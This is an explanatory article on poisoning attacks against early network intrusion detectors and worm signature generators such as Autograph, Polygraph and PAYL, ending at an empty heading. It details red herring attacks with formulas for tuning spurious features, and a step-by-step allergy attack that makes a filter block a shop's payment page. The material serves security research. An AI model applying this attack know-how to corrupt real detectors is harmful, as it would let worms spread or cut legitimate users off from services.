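# Poisoning of intrusion and anomaly detectors before deep learning

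## How detectors learned from network traffic, and who could write their training data

An intrusion detection system monitors computers and networks for signs of attack. It usually sits where an organization's network meets the Internet and inspects the traffic crossing between them. Some systems search that traffic for signatures, which are byte patterns that identify known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, use a statistical model of normal traffic and raise an alert when something departs from it. By the early 2000s, researchers were using machine learning to derive both signatures and models from captured traffic rather than relying on an expert to write them.

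Anyone on the Internet can send packets to a public server, and those packets may become part of the data its defenses learn from. An attacker poisons a detector by influencing this training data to corrupt what the detector learns. Early research dealt with systems that generate worm signatures and anomaly detectors that update themselves, and later with support vector machines, a standard kind of learned classifier.

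### Worms and the case for automatic signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine through a software flaw, without human help. It spreads easily on networks where many machines run the same flawed software. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, traces this danger back to 1988. The speed of later worms made it acute. Code Red infected more than 359,000 hosts in July 2001, doubling about every 37 minutes. Slammer, released in January 2003, fitted into a single 404-byte packet and reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003).

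Administrators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking all packets bound for the port that Slammer attacked. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Blocking the port also caused little disruption, since little important traffic used it. The same measure against a worm that attacks web servers would shut down the web. To stop such a worm without blocking legitimate visitors, a filter has to check the content of the traffic against a signature.

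People still wrote signatures by hand. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) describes network operators who noticed odd behavior, consulted each other, studied packet traces and published a signature, which took hours or longer. In the paper's simulation of a worm like Code Red, more than a quarter of the 338,652 vulnerable hosts were infected after 150 minutes.

### How a generator learns a signature

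An automatic signature generator works in two stages, which Newsome, Karp and Song described in *Paragraph* (2006). Its input is a stream of flows, each the reassembled content of one network connection. A classifier first sorts the flows into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. A learner then builds a signature from content that distinguishes the suspicious pool from the innocuous one.

The generators use one classifier to build another because the initial one is unfit for everyday filtering. It may be too slow or too crude. TaintCheck, a tool that monitors a server's execution, recognizes exploits very accurately but slows the server badly. Among the cruder methods, some generators took everything that arrived at a honeypot, a decoy machine that legitimate users have no reason to contact, and others relied on signs of port scanning. An anomaly detector can also serve as the initial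 classifier.

The finished signature can match a harmless flow (a false positive) or miss an attack (a false negative). If the system blocks every flow that matches, false positives cut off legitimate users and false negatives let infections through.

Kim and Karp's system, Autograph, is a simple example of the whole sequence, from collecting suspicious traffic to producing signatures. A worm that picks addresses at random will often try machines that do not exist, so Autograph treats an outside machine as a scanner once it has made failed connections to more than a set number of internal addresses (the thresholds tried were one, two and four). It files all of the scanner's successful connections as suspicious for the next 24 hours. It then cuts the suspicious payloads into blocks whose boundaries depend on the content, so an inserted byte disturbs only the blocks near it. The block that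 occurs in the most flows becomes a signature. Autograph sets aside the flows containing it and repeats the step until its signatures cover a chosen share of the suspicious flows.

On a 24-hour trace from a research lab in Berkeley, about 5 percent of the suspicious flows were harmless. When the signatures covered between 90 and 94.8 percent of the suspicious flows, they caught every known worm flow and nothing else. Above 95 percent, Autograph began to generate signatures from the harmless flows. Kim and Karp tested the signatures on the same trace used to generate them, and they did not expect that exact range to hold elsewhere.

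Collecting samples quickly was harder. In the simulation, a typical monitor working alone needed over 9,000 seconds to collect five samples of a new worm. When 63 monitors shared the addresses of scanners, the first to collect five did so after about 1,500 seconds. A generator therefore had to learn from a handful of samples while the worm was still spreading, which left little time for anyone to vet them.

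The port-scan rule also lets outsiders place flows of their choice in the suspicious pool, since they need only make a few failed connections and then a successful one. Autograph ignores blocks that come from a single source address, so attackers need at least two machines, but someone spreading a worm can easily meet that requirement. Kim and Karp recognized that an attacker could also forge the source address of a scan to push an innocent party's traffic into signature generation. They proposed answering each probe and listing only the sources that complete the exchange, which exposes forged addresses but does not stop an attacker who scans from machines he controls.

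### Polymorphic worms and Polygraph's three signature types

Autograph's signatures are single, unbroken byte strings, and they work as long as every copy of a worm contains the same long string. A polymorphic worm changes its content with each infection, typically by encrypting its main code under a new key and disguising the short routine that decrypts it. Virus writers did this routinely, and free software for it was available, but no polymorphic Internet worm had appeared when Kim and Karp wrote.

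In 2005 Newsome, Karp and Song argued in *Polygraph* that worms that vary their bytes from copy to copy still have a fixed part. A virus on a disk can vary all its bytes, but a worm must first break into a server through a particular flaw, and that flaw determines some of what the worm sends. Every working copy of the exploit must therefore contain certain byte strings, called invariants. The researchers surveyed more than fifteen vulnerabilities and found invariants in nearly all of them.

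Polygraph's main example was an exploit against the Apache web server. The attacker sends a web request with two "Host" headers, and the server joins their contents in a buffer that is too small. The overflow replaces a return address, which determines where the processor continues, with one that leads to the attacker's code. The request must contain "GET", "HTTP/1.1", "Host:" twice, and the leading bytes of the new address, FF BF in hexadecimal, but everything else can vary. Each of these strings also appears in innocent traffic, so Polygraph combines several such strings, or tokens, in one of three ways.

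| Signature for the Apache exploit | When a flow matches | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest common substring | It contains "HTTP/1.1" and a line break | 92.5% |
| Best single substring | It contains FF BF | 0.008% |
| Conjunction | It contains all the tokens, in any order | 0.0024% |
| Token subsequence | It contains all the tokens, in a fixed order | 0.0008% |
| Bayes | The scores of its tokens add up to more than a threshold | 0.008% |

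None of the five missed a worm sample. The false-positive rates come from a trace of 125,301 flows, so the rates in the last three rows correspond to roughly three, one and ten false positives. The ranking is plausible, since a stricter pattern should match fewer flows by accident, but the differences are based on very few flows.

For its Bayes signature, Polygraph estimates the probability *t* that a worm flow contains a given token, using the suspicious pool, and the probability *s* that an innocuous flow does, using mainly the innocuous pool. The token's score depends on the logarithm of *t*/*s*, and a flow's total is the sum of the scores of the tokens it contains. Polygraph sets the threshold by scoring both pools and capping the false positives. In the Apache example, the token FF BF scored 3.15 against a threshold of 1.99, while the other five tokens together added less than 0.12.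 The signature therefore effectively tested for one two-byte string, which explains why it did no better than the best single substring. Someone who can add flows to either pool can change these scores and therefore the threshold.

Conjunction and token-subsequence signatures keep whatever all the samples have in common. With only two worm samples, Polygraph kept strings that the two shared by coincidence, so the signatures missed all other copies of the worm. Three samples were enough to prevent this when the variable bytes were random.

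An innocuous flow in the suspicious pool causes the opposite trouble, because it removes tokens the worm needs from the common set. Polygraph therefore grouped similar flows first and derived one signature per group. In tests with five worm flows, the grouped signatures caught every worm sample even when innocuous flows made up 91 percent of the pool. The Bayes signature worked with up to 80 percent noise and failed completely beyond that, because it considered only tokens found in at least a fifth of the suspicious flows. These are good results for accidental noise, but Newsome and colleagues drew the innocuous flows at random from ordinary traffic, and an attacker would choose them.

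### Anomaly detectors and the need to retrain

A signature generator has to wait for several samples of an attack. An anomaly detector can in principle catch the first one, because it learns only what normal traffic looks like. PAYL, which Wang and Stolfo introduced in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* in 2004, does this by counting bytes. For each port and payload length it records how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs on average, and how much that frequency varies. It then gives a new payload the distance

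d = Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ| / (σᵢ + α), summed over all 256 byte values,

where xᵢ is the frequency of byte value *i* in the new payload, mᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation in training, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A threshold of 256 lets each byte value stray from its mean by about one standard deviation. PAYL can train on unlabelled traffic, on the assumption that attacks are a minority of it and look different from the rest.

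Normal traffic changes over time. Wang and Stolfo trained PAYL on traffic that reached Columbia University's computer science web server in August 2003, and the model flagged 1.3 percent of the packets from September. A model trained on September's own traffic flagged only 0.09 percent, though that rate is biased low because the model was scoring its own training data. Most of the extra flagged packets came from PDF files, which people had begun to upload during the student application season. Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues noted in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* that legitimate changes like this increase the number of alerts if the detector does not adapt.

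PAYL can keep learning while it runs. After *N* samples, a new value x shifts the mean m by (x − m)/(N + 1), so each new packet has less effect as *N* grows. The operator can add a decay parameter that favors recent samples. Faster decay helps the model track legitimate changes in traffic, but it also gives more weight to whatever an attacker has sent recently.

*Anagram* (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, 2006) records every distinct string of, say, five consecutive bytes that occurs in training. It stores them in a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item has been stored. A packet's score is the share of its strings that did not occur in training. In one test, the detector caught all the sample worms and raised false alarms on about 0.006 percent of packets.

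Anagram does not count how often strings appear, so clean training data is essential. A single bad packet makes it treat every string in that packet as normal, whereas in PAYL the same packet only slightly shifts an average. The designers therefore dropped training packets in which more than 5 percent of the strings matched known attacks and viruses. They conceded that Anagram could not by itself detect poisoning that used material missing from this known set.

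### Poisoning, evasion and three powers of the attacker

Polymorphism is a form of evasion in which the attacker changes the attack so that an already trained detector misses it. Kolesnikov, Dagon and Lee built a worm that defeated PAYL by sampling a site's traffic and padding itself until its byte frequencies looked normal. The worm left PAYL's model unchanged, whereas poisoning changes the model. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) made the same distinction in general terms, between "causative" attacks, which influence training, and "exploratory" attacks, which probe or analyze the trained system without influencing training. They warned that detectors which learn continuously may make causative attacks easier, and that gradual ones may be hard to notice.

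They also distinguished integrity attacks, which get intrusions past the detector, from availability attacks, which cause so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the detector becomes useless and its operators may switch it off.

A defense against evasion may not protect against poisoning. Wang and colleagues, who designed Anagram, proposed testing secret, randomly chosen portions of each packet so that an attacker would not know where to put the padding. They acknowledged that this did not address attacks on training.

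Researchers studied the poisoning of signature generators before any real campaign had attempted it. When Newsome and colleagues published their attacks on Polygraph, their own system, no automatic worm-signature generator was in wide use, and real worms still sent nearly identical payloads each time. Hamsa, a newer generator with a similar design, was also a research system. The experiments tested the algorithms and provide little evidence of what worm authors were doing. Newsome and colleagues expected trouble because the wide deployment of spam filters had already led spammers to adapt.

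They distinguished three powers an attacker might have. One is control over the features of the attack samples. A worm's author has to keep the invariants but can fill much of the remaining space with anything, including spurious features, which are tokens meant only to mislead the learner. A more accurate initial classifier does not remove this power, because the samples are attacks and are correctly labeled.

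An attacker may also be able to poison the suspicious pool by getting flows that are not attacks labelled as attacks. How hard this is depends on the initial classifier. It is easy if the classifier is a port-scan rule. Newsome and colleagues held that a monitor such as TaintCheck prevents it, since it flags a flow only when that flow exploits the software, though it also makes the server much slower.

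The attacker may also be able to poison the innocuous pool, either with attacks that the initial classifier misses or with harmless flows that contain the worm's tokens. A correct signature then seems to cause false positives, and the generator may discard it. Polygraph's designers foresaw this in 2005 and suggested collecting the pool at many sites, or using traffic about a month old so that an attacker would have to wait that long between creating a worm and releasing it. But an old pool may lack content that has since become common, just as PAYL's August model lacked September's PDF files, and a learner that relies on the pool can mistake that content for a sign of a worm.

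## Red herring attacks: correctly labelled samples that mislead the learner

In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues showed that signatures can fail even when a monitor such as TaintCheck keeps every harmless flow out of the suspicious pool. They described a delusive adversary, an attacker whose training samples are all correctly labelled but built to mislead. Each sample is a working copy of the worm, but the attacker chooses what else it contains, which can be enough to make the learner produce a signature that later copies evade.

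Few learning algorithms have useful guarantees when a worm's author chooses samples to mislead the learner. Proofs that an algorithm learns quickly tend to assume that features occur in the samples at random, or that a helpful teacher picks the examples.

Later research applied the idea beyond the generators it was aimed at. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) took the term "delusive" from Newsome and colleagues and applied it to attackers who slightly alter a deep network's training examples without changing their labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) credits *Paragraph*, with its red herring attacks, as the first work to suggest that an attacker can make a classifier fail without controlling the labels.

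In a red herring attack, the attacker adds spurious features to early copies of a worm so that the learner builds them into its signature, then leaves them out of later copies. This is a causative integrity attack in the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues.

Polygraph's conjunction learner is the natural target. It keeps every token that all the suspicious samples share and drops a token only after receiving a sample without it. It cannot distinguish a token that the exploit needs from one that the attacker chose to repeat.

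Newsome and colleagues had already named the red herring attack a year earlier, in *Polygraph*, and tested a simpler related case. The Apache exploit leaves about 900 bytes for the attacker to fill. They restricted each of these bytes to one of two values, so copies of the worm shared many short strings by chance. With fully random bytes, the conjunction and token-subsequence learners had needed only three samples to produce signatures that caught other copies, but now they needed more. The Bayes signature still worked, because a flow can match it without containing every token. The attacks in *Paragraph* plant such misleading strings deliberately.

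### Spurious features that appear at random

In the randomized form of the attack, the attacker chooses α spurious features and includes each one in each copy of the worm with probability *p*. Suppose the learner has collected *s* samples. A given spurious feature is in the signature only if all *s* samples happened to contain it, which has probability p^s. On average, then, α·p^s spurious features end up in the signature. A new copy of the worm matches only if it contains all of them, and each is present with probability *p*, so it matches with probability p^(α·p^s). The expected false negative rate is therefore

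F[s] = 1 − p^(α·p^s).

Suppose a worm has 400 spurious features, each copy includes each feature with probability 0.995, and the learner trains on 100 samples. A feature appears in all 100 samples with probability 0.995^100, or about 0.606, so about 242 of the 400 enter the signature. A new copy contains all 242 with probability 0.995^242, or about 0.30. About 70 percent of new copies therefore escape detection, although a typical copy lacks only two of the 400 features.

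The derivation is approximate because it puts an average number of features into the exponent. Treating each feature separately gives the exact rate, 1 − (1 − p^s·(1 − p))^α, which is also 70 percent in this example.

The operator would have trouble noticing the problem from the training data. The signature matches all 100 samples in the suspicious pool, by construction. It also matches almost nothing in the innocuous pool, because the extra tokens make it more specific. The signature looks excellent on both checks, and it fails only on copies that the learner has not yet received.

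A larger *p* puts more spurious features into the signature, but it also makes each of them more likely to appear in the next copy. To find the best compromise for a given *s*, the attacker has to make p^s·ln *p* as negative as possible. Its derivative is p^(s−1)·(s·ln *p* + 1), which is zero when

p = e^(−1/s).

At that value the signature keeps α/e of the spurious features, or about 37 percent, and the miss rate is 1 − e^(−α/(e·s)). For 100 samples the best *p* is 0.990, which raises the miss rate in the example from 70 to 77 percent.

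The attacker has to fix *p* before release, however, and the number of samples keeps growing. With 400 spurious features the formula gives these miss rates:

| Samples seen | p = 0.900 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 52% | 28% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 1% | 14% |

A low probability makes the first signatures almost useless, but the learner soon recovers. A high one lets fewer copies through at a time, but for much longer. Newsome and colleagues suggested that a worm's author start from the number of machines he wants to infect, estimate how many samples the learner will have collected by then, and choose *p* to keep the miss rate high at that point. They presented 0.999 as the best choice for 500 samples, but by their own formula 0.999 is best for about 1,000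 samples and 0.998 is best for 500.

All of this assumes the learner trains on every sample it has collected. A generator that used only its latest ten samples would do much worse. Against a worm with *p* = 0.995, it would stay at the 85 percent in the table's first row no matter how long it ran.

Newsome and colleagues tried the attack with a real exploit for the ATPhttpd web server, in which an overlong URL overwrites a return address. The exploit already contained 800 bytes of padding, which it needed to overflow the buffer. They replaced the padding with 400 two-byte features, so the attack added nothing to the worm's length. Each pair of bytes held the number of its own position with probability *p*, and a random value otherwise. They also used random bytes in place of the encrypted attack code.

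For each sample size, they generated that many worms, ran Polygraph's conjunction learner on them, and tested the signature on 1,000 new worms. The measured miss rates agreed with the formula for the two probabilities they tested, 0.900 and 0.995. The curve for 0.999 is only a prediction, but the mechanism is the same and there is little reason to doubt it. Four hundred features was a conservative number, since an attacker could fit more by adding HTTP headers to the request.

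### Dropping one feature at a time

The dropped form of the attack does not depend on chance. At first every copy of the worm contains all α spurious features, so the first signature requires them all. Once that signature is in use, the attacker removes one feature from all new copies, which then no longer match the signature and get through.

Eventually one of these copies reaches the learner, which deletes the token from the signature because it is no longer common to all the samples. The updated signature matches the worm again, and the attacker removes another feature. Each new sample exposes only one spurious feature, so the signature misses every new copy until the learner has received α samples, and none after that.

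This result assumes that the learner issues a new signature after every sample and that the attacker reacts at once. In practice, a signature takes time to generate and distribute, and the delay helps the attacker, who does not reveal the next feature until the update is in place. The worm can spread freely for at least α times as long as one update takes. If an update took one minute, 400 features would give the worm more than six and a half hours, whereas Slammer reached most of its victims in ten minutes.

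The attacker can leave a randomized worm alone after release, because each copy draws its own features regardless of what the defenders do. With the dropped form, the attacker must find out when a signature that matches the current copies has come into use, and must have a way to change what the already infected machines send.

The timing need not be exact. An attacker who drops a feature too early wastes it, because the worm was already getting through. If he drops it late, filters block the worm until he does, but he keeps all his remaining features. Dropping features is therefore practical, though the attacker must still be able to control the worm, whereas the randomized form works even after he has abandoned the worm.

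### How far the worm spreads

A high miss rate matters only if it lasts long enough for the worm to infect many machines. To estimate this, Newsome and colleagues modeled a worm that scans addresses uniformly at random. There are *N* addresses in total, *V* vulnerable hosts, and *L* addresses where the learner is listening. On average the worm makes N/L scans between one sample and the next. Each scan reaches a particular vulnerable host with probability 1/N and gets past the current signature with probability F. Between two samples, then, a vulnerable host that is still clean becomes infected with probability

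q = 1 − (1 − F/N)^(N/L).

Multiplying *q* by the number of clean vulnerable hosts gives the expected number of new infections, and adding these up sample by sample gives the size of the outbreak.

The worm's speed does not affect the result, because a worm that scans faster infects more hosts per minute but also delivers more samples per minute, in the same proportion.

They set *V* to one million, *L* to 1,000 and *N* to 2^32, the number of possible 32-bit Internet addresses. For comparison, they took a polymorphic worm that varies everything it can but plants no red herrings, and assumed the learner needs five samples to produce a correct signature. That worm infects 4,990 hosts before the signature stops it, which is 0.499 percent of the vulnerable hosts (the paper misprints this as .0499 percent). With 400 spurious features, the dropped form infects 330,000 hosts, and the randomized form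 with *p* = 0.999 infects 305,000.

A simpler version of the formula explains why the last two numbers are so close. When *N* is large, the infected share of the vulnerable hosts is very nearly

1 − e^(−M/L),

where *M* is the sum of the miss rates over all the samples. For the ordinary polymorphic worm *M* is 5. For the dropped form it is 400, one for each spurious feature, and for the randomized form it comes to about 364.

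Apart from the first few scans, when no signature exists yet, *M* cannot exceed the number of spurious features. A copy escapes only if it lacks a feature in the signature, so whenever such a copy reaches the learner, the learner permanently removes at least one spurious feature from the signature. The dropped form loses exactly one feature per sample, so it is the most damaging use of 400 features against this learner. The randomized form approaches the same limit as *p* approaches 1. At lower values of *p*, a single sample often removes several features, and the same calculation gives about 230,000 infected hosts for *p* = 0.995 and only about 40,000 for *p* = 0.900.

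Most of the model's assumptions favor the defender:

- The learner recognizes every worm scan that reaches one of its addresses.
- It produces a new signature instantly, and the signature reaches every vulnerable host instantly.
- The worm wastes scans on machines that it has already infected. A coordinated worm could scan each address once and leave the addresses most likely to belong to the learner until last.

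Newsome and colleagues concluded that the conjunction learner was unsuitable for a distributed defense, since it failed even under these conditions.

Other simplifications help the attacker. In the model, nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the outbreak, and the author of the dropped worm learns of every update at once. The model also leaves out time, which makes the randomized worm look more effective than it would be. With *p* = 0.999, only about a third of its scans get past the first signatures, so it would spread about a third as fast as an unfiltered worm and give administrators more time to react.

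The size of the outbreak also depends heavily on the number of monitored addresses. With 10,000 instead of 1,000, the dropped form would infect about 39,000 hosts, or 3.9 percent. An attacker could restore the original 33 percent with 4,000 spurious features, but at two bytes each they would take up 8,000 bytes in every copy of the worm.

A later model, in Valizadeh and van Dijk's *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes* (2019), shows how much this coverage can matter. It also assumes that signatures update and spread without delay, and again the worm's scanning rate does not affect the final number of infections. In one example, the defender learns slowly. Its miss rate after *l* samples is (1000/(l + 1000))², which adds up to an *M* of about 1,000, more than twice that of the dropped red herring attack. Yet the worm infects only about 80 of 350,000 vulnerable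 hosts, because the defender captures one malicious packet in a thousand, whereas the learner in Newsome and colleagues' model sees one scan in 4.3 million.

If their learner had the same coverage as Valizadeh and van Dijk's, the dropped attack would infect fewer than 100 of the million hosts. The 33 percent therefore reflects sparse monitoring as much as red herrings. But covering one scan in a thousand requires correctly recognizing worm traffic at more than four million addresses, which would be difficult with a monitor that slows its server as badly as TaintCheck does.

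Thirteen years after *Paragraph*, Valizadeh and van Dijk left misleading samples out of their model. They considered such attacks possible in theory but wrote that nobody had observed them in the wild. Worm authors usually did not change their malware's attack method after releasing it.

### Why clustering does not help

Polygraph defends against accidental noise by grouping similar flows into clusters. Each flow starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combined signature would cause the fewest false positives, and it stops when any further merge would cause too many. Worm samples tend to end up together, separate from stray innocuous flows.

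Newsome and colleagues explained why this does nothing against red herrings. If all the worm samples land in one cluster, which is likely, the signature is the same as it would be without clustering. If they land in two, the result is worse. Let *W* stand for the tokens that the exploit needs, and suppose that the samples in one cluster share the spurious features *a*, *b* and *c*, while those in the other share *b*, *c* and *d*. A single merged cluster would give the signature

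W and b and c.

Two separate clusters give two signatures, and a flow has to match at least one of them:

(W and a and b and c) or (W and b and c and d).

This is the same as requiring *W*, *b* and *c*, plus either *a* or *d*. It is stricter than the merged signature, so it misses more worms. Clustering guards against foreign flows, which make a signature too loose, but red herrings make it too tight.

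Token-subsequence signatures have the same weakness because they also require every token. Hamsa's signatures are conjunctions too, but Hamsa is less vulnerable because it stops adding tokens once a signature is specific enough.

The problem extends beyond Polygraph's method. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song proved lower bounds on the number of mistakes an attacker can force on any learner that extracts patterns from samples. They assumed that a worm has *n* essential tokens and that the attacker can add decoys for each, so that the learner has *r* equally plausible candidates for each one. All labels are correct, and the learner may use any algorithm.

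Venkataraman and colleagues showed that an attacker can force a learner that is allowed no false positives to miss at least n·(r − 1) worm samples. With four essential tokens and 100 decoys for each (n = 4, r = 101), that is 400 misses, the same number that the dropped form of the attack achieves with 400 spurious features. For a deterministic learner that may err in both directions, the guaranteed minimum is only n·log r errors, or about 27 in this example using base 2. A conjunction learner behaves like the learner that is allowed no false positives. It keeps every token that the samples have not ruled out, which protects legitimate traffic but lets the attacker use each decoy to cause a separate miss.

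### Why the Bayes threshold resists

Polygraph's Bayes learner accepts some false positives, and neither form of the red herring attack works against it. Newsome and colleagues attributed this resistance to the way Polygraph sets the threshold for a flow's total score.

The dropped red herring attack would also defeat a learner that keeps false positives to a minimum by setting its threshold as high as possible while still catching every worm sample in the suspicious pool. Spurious features that occur in every worm sample and never in normal traffic count as strong evidence of a worm, so they would raise the score of every worm sample in the pool, and the threshold would rise too. The attacker could then remove one feature, and new copies of the worm would score just below the threshold. When the learner received such a copy, it would lower the threshold a little, and the attacker would remove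 the next feature, just as with a conjunction signature.

Polygraph instead sets the threshold by capping false positives in the innocuous pool. Spurious features that never occur in normal traffic do not change the score of any innocuous flow, so they do not change the threshold. In the Apache example, the essential token FF BF alone exceeded the threshold. Adding several hundred red herrings to the worm would raise its score much further, but the signature would still catch a later copy without them, because that copy would still contain FF BF.

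The randomized form fails for the same reason. Scores rise by different amounts because some copies contain more spurious features than others, but no copy scores lower than it would have without them, so any effect the attack has makes the worm easier to catch.

This protection depends on the innocuous pool not containing the spurious features. If the attacker takes them from legitimate traffic, some innocuous flows may also get high scores. Polygraph then has to raise the threshold to cap false positives, and later copies of the worm without these features may score below it.

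## Allergy attacks: making a defense block legitimate traffic

A red herring attack makes a signature too narrow, so the worm gets past it. An attacker who can put flows into the suspicious pool can also make the generator produce a signature that matches ordinary traffic. A filter that uses this signature then blocks legitimate users. Chung and Mok called this an allergy attack in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006).

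Chung and Mok considered the allergy attack potentially more serious than the better-known problem of signatures that fail against polymorphic worms. A signature that misses a worm leaves the network about as exposed as before, whereas an allergy attack causes an outage through the signature generator itself. They acknowledged that machine-learning researchers already knew of a similar problem, "detraining", but they had seen no demonstration of its practical effect on a real intrusion detection system.

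In the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, an allergy attack is a causative availability attack. The taxonomy also distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim at a particular item, from indiscriminate ones. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants a filter to block sales traffic to a competitor's web store, which would be a targeted attack. An attacker who copied text found in nearly every web request would block visitors indiscriminately.

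### From a port scan to a blocked customer

Chung and Mok attacked Autograph. As Barreno and colleagues describe the attack, a machine first scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as an infected host, then sends packets that imitate traffic to the resource the attacker wants to block.

Autograph's published rules show how this could work. Suppose the target is an online shop's payment page, and the shop runs Autograph with settings that did well in Kim and Karp's simulations. Autograph then treats an outside machine as a scanner after it fails to connect to more than two internal addresses, and generates signatures once it holds more than 15 suspicious flows for one port. In the simulations, accidental noise produced no harmful signatures with these settings, and Autograph identified a new worm before the worm had infected 2 percent of the vulnerable hosts.

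1. The attacker uses two machines, because Autograph ignores content that comes from a single source. Each machine tries to connect to three unused addresses on the shop's network, and Autograph lists both as scanners.
2. Each machine then requests the payment page eight times. The attacker copies a real customer's request and varies only what differs between customers, such as cookies. All 16 requests enter the suspicious pool, although none contains an attack.
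3. About ten minutes later, Autograph cuts the requests into blocks. One block, containing "/store/checkout/payment-details", occurs in all 16 requests and comes from two sources, so it ranks first.
4. Autograph publishes this block as a signature for web traffic.
5. A customer tries to pay. The browser's request contains the same string, and the filter drops it.

The attack takes 22 connections, six of which fail. It may not work the first time, because the attacker does not know exactly where Autograph will cut the requests into blocks, and a block that includes some of the varying text will not recur. He can try again with a longer stretch of fixed text.

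The harm to the customer depends on the equipment that applies the signature. Some routers drop only the matching flow. Bro, a widely used intrusion detection system, could instead have the router block every address that had sent a known worm payload. A customer who requested the payment page once would then lose access to the whole site.

Sharing signatures could spread the damage. Kim and Karp envisaged that the first monitor to identify a worm would send the worm's signature almost instantly to everyone who wanted to filter it. A false signature would spread just as fast. A signature based on the address of one shop's payment page would do little harm elsewhere, but one based on a string from popular shop software could block customers at every site that runs the software.

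### Keeping ordinary requests out of the pool

A short blog summary of Chung and Mok's paper, *Paper 4* (2007), traces the weakness to signature generators that use one method to detect attacks and another to build signatures. Autograph classifies a flow by its sender's earlier behavior, then builds the signature from the flow's bytes without checking that those bytes are related to that behavior.

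Raising the scan rule's threshold from one address to four would require the attacker to make only three more failed connections per machine, but it would greatly weaken the defense. In Kim and Karp's simulation, a typical monitor working alone with the higher threshold collected no worm samples in the first 10,000 seconds.

Honeypots are even easier to abuse, because everything that reaches them counts as suspicious and the attacker does not need to scan first. In *Network-based and Attack-resilient Length Signature Generation for Zero-day Polymorphic Worms*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2007) warned that attackers may send legitimate traffic to a network of honeypots to pollute the pool of suspicious traffic. They were concerned that this would spoil a worm's signature, but the same flows could also produce a signature that matches normal traffic.

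A monitor such as TaintCheck would keep the shop's payment requests out of the pool, since they don't exploit anything. The attacker would then need a working exploit, but he could pad it with text from ordinary requests. If that text recurred more often than any block from the exploit itself, a generator like Autograph would choose it as the signature.

A conjunction learner would resist this version of the attack, because its signature would require the exploit's invariants as well as the ordinary text, and a customer's request would not contain both. But if the attacker can fill the pool entirely with ordinary requests, the signature will consist of ordinary tokens and match customers' requests too. A later check would then have to reject it.

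### Testing signatures against normal traffic

The obvious remedy is to test new signatures against a corpus of normal traffic and reject any that match too much of it. Autograph had a simple form of this check, a signature blacklist. Kim and Karp suggested that an administrator run the system for a training period, read the signatures it produced and blacklist any that matched common harmless traffic. Their example was "GET /index.html HTTP/1.0", an ordinary request for a home page. Autograph would then discard any candidate that was a substring of a blacklisted entry.

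This gives limited protection, because the payment page may never have appeared during the training period. The substring rule also rejects a candidate only if a blacklisted entry contains it. A candidate that contains the whole home-page request plus the first few bytes of the next line is longer than the blacklisted entry, so it passes, yet it could still match many visitors' requests.

Testing against recorded traffic is more thorough, and Polygraph already used its innocuous pool to estimate false positives. In the shop example, such a test would reject the signature if the pool contained enough customer payments.

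Chung and Mok argued in a second paper, in 2007, that this was not a general solution. They presented two more advanced allergy attacks that defeat a corpus check when normal traffic has certain common properties. They also proposed measuring the damage with page rank, which scores a web page by how likely someone following links at random is to reach it. By this measure, blocking a site's main pages does more damage than blocking obscure ones. Barreno and colleagues cite the same paper for showing that attackers can easily forge some parts of web requests that detectors use as features.

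A corpus check is limited because the operator has to tolerate a few false positives, which even genuine worm signatures cause. In Polygraph's Apache example, the string FF BF matched about ten of 125,301 innocuous flows. A check lenient enough to accept that signature would also accept one that matched requests for any page requested ten or fewer times in the same trace.

An attacker could therefore block many minor pages one at a time. If a site had 5,000 pages with ten requests each, those requests would make up 40 percent of a trace that size, yet every signature would pass. The attacker would have to send far more requests than to block one page. The operator could limit the combined false positives of all signatures, but the attacker might then use up that allowance and leave no room for a real worm's signature.

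The check also fails to protect pages published after the operator collected the corpus. The corpus doesn't contain these pages, so a signature that matches one seems to cause no false positives. With the month-old corpus that Polygraph's designers had suggested, the check would not protect a new product page or a breaking news story, which may be what most visitors want. More recent traffic would cover these pages but would make the corpus easier to poison.

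### Measurements from a spam filter

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues published detailed measurements of the same kind of denial of service on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns a score for each word from labelled email. Barreno and colleagues reviewed the attacks two years later. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message, but the filter always trained on his messages as spam. The labels were correct, as in a red herring attack, and the harm came from including words common in legitimate email.

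In the indiscriminate version, each attack message contained a whole dictionary, so that SpamBayes would associate ordinary words with spam. The researchers started from a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. An idealized attack that included every possible word soon made the filter classify all legitimate mail as spam. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups did much more damage than an ordinary English dictionary, because it also contained slang and common misspellings. Even the ordinary dictionary made the filter classify about 10 percent of legitimate messages as spam, which the researchers considered enough to make it unusable.

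In the targeted version, the attacker tried to block one particular email, such as an order to a competitor. The researchers gave the attacker a 50 percent chance of guessing each word of the message and averaged the results over 200 target messages. The effect on the target was comparable to that of the Usenet attack. Guessing half the words was enough because the scores of the words the attacker included rose sharply, while the scores of the missed words fell only slightly.

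These results don't show how often attacks on worm filters would succeed, because worm filters combine features differently and may test signatures before using them. The nearest equivalent is Polygraph's Bayes learner, which also adds up token scores. The consequences also differ, since a misclassified email may still be in the spam folder, while a web request dropped at the network edge never reaches the shop.

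### What a saboteur needs, compared with a worm's author

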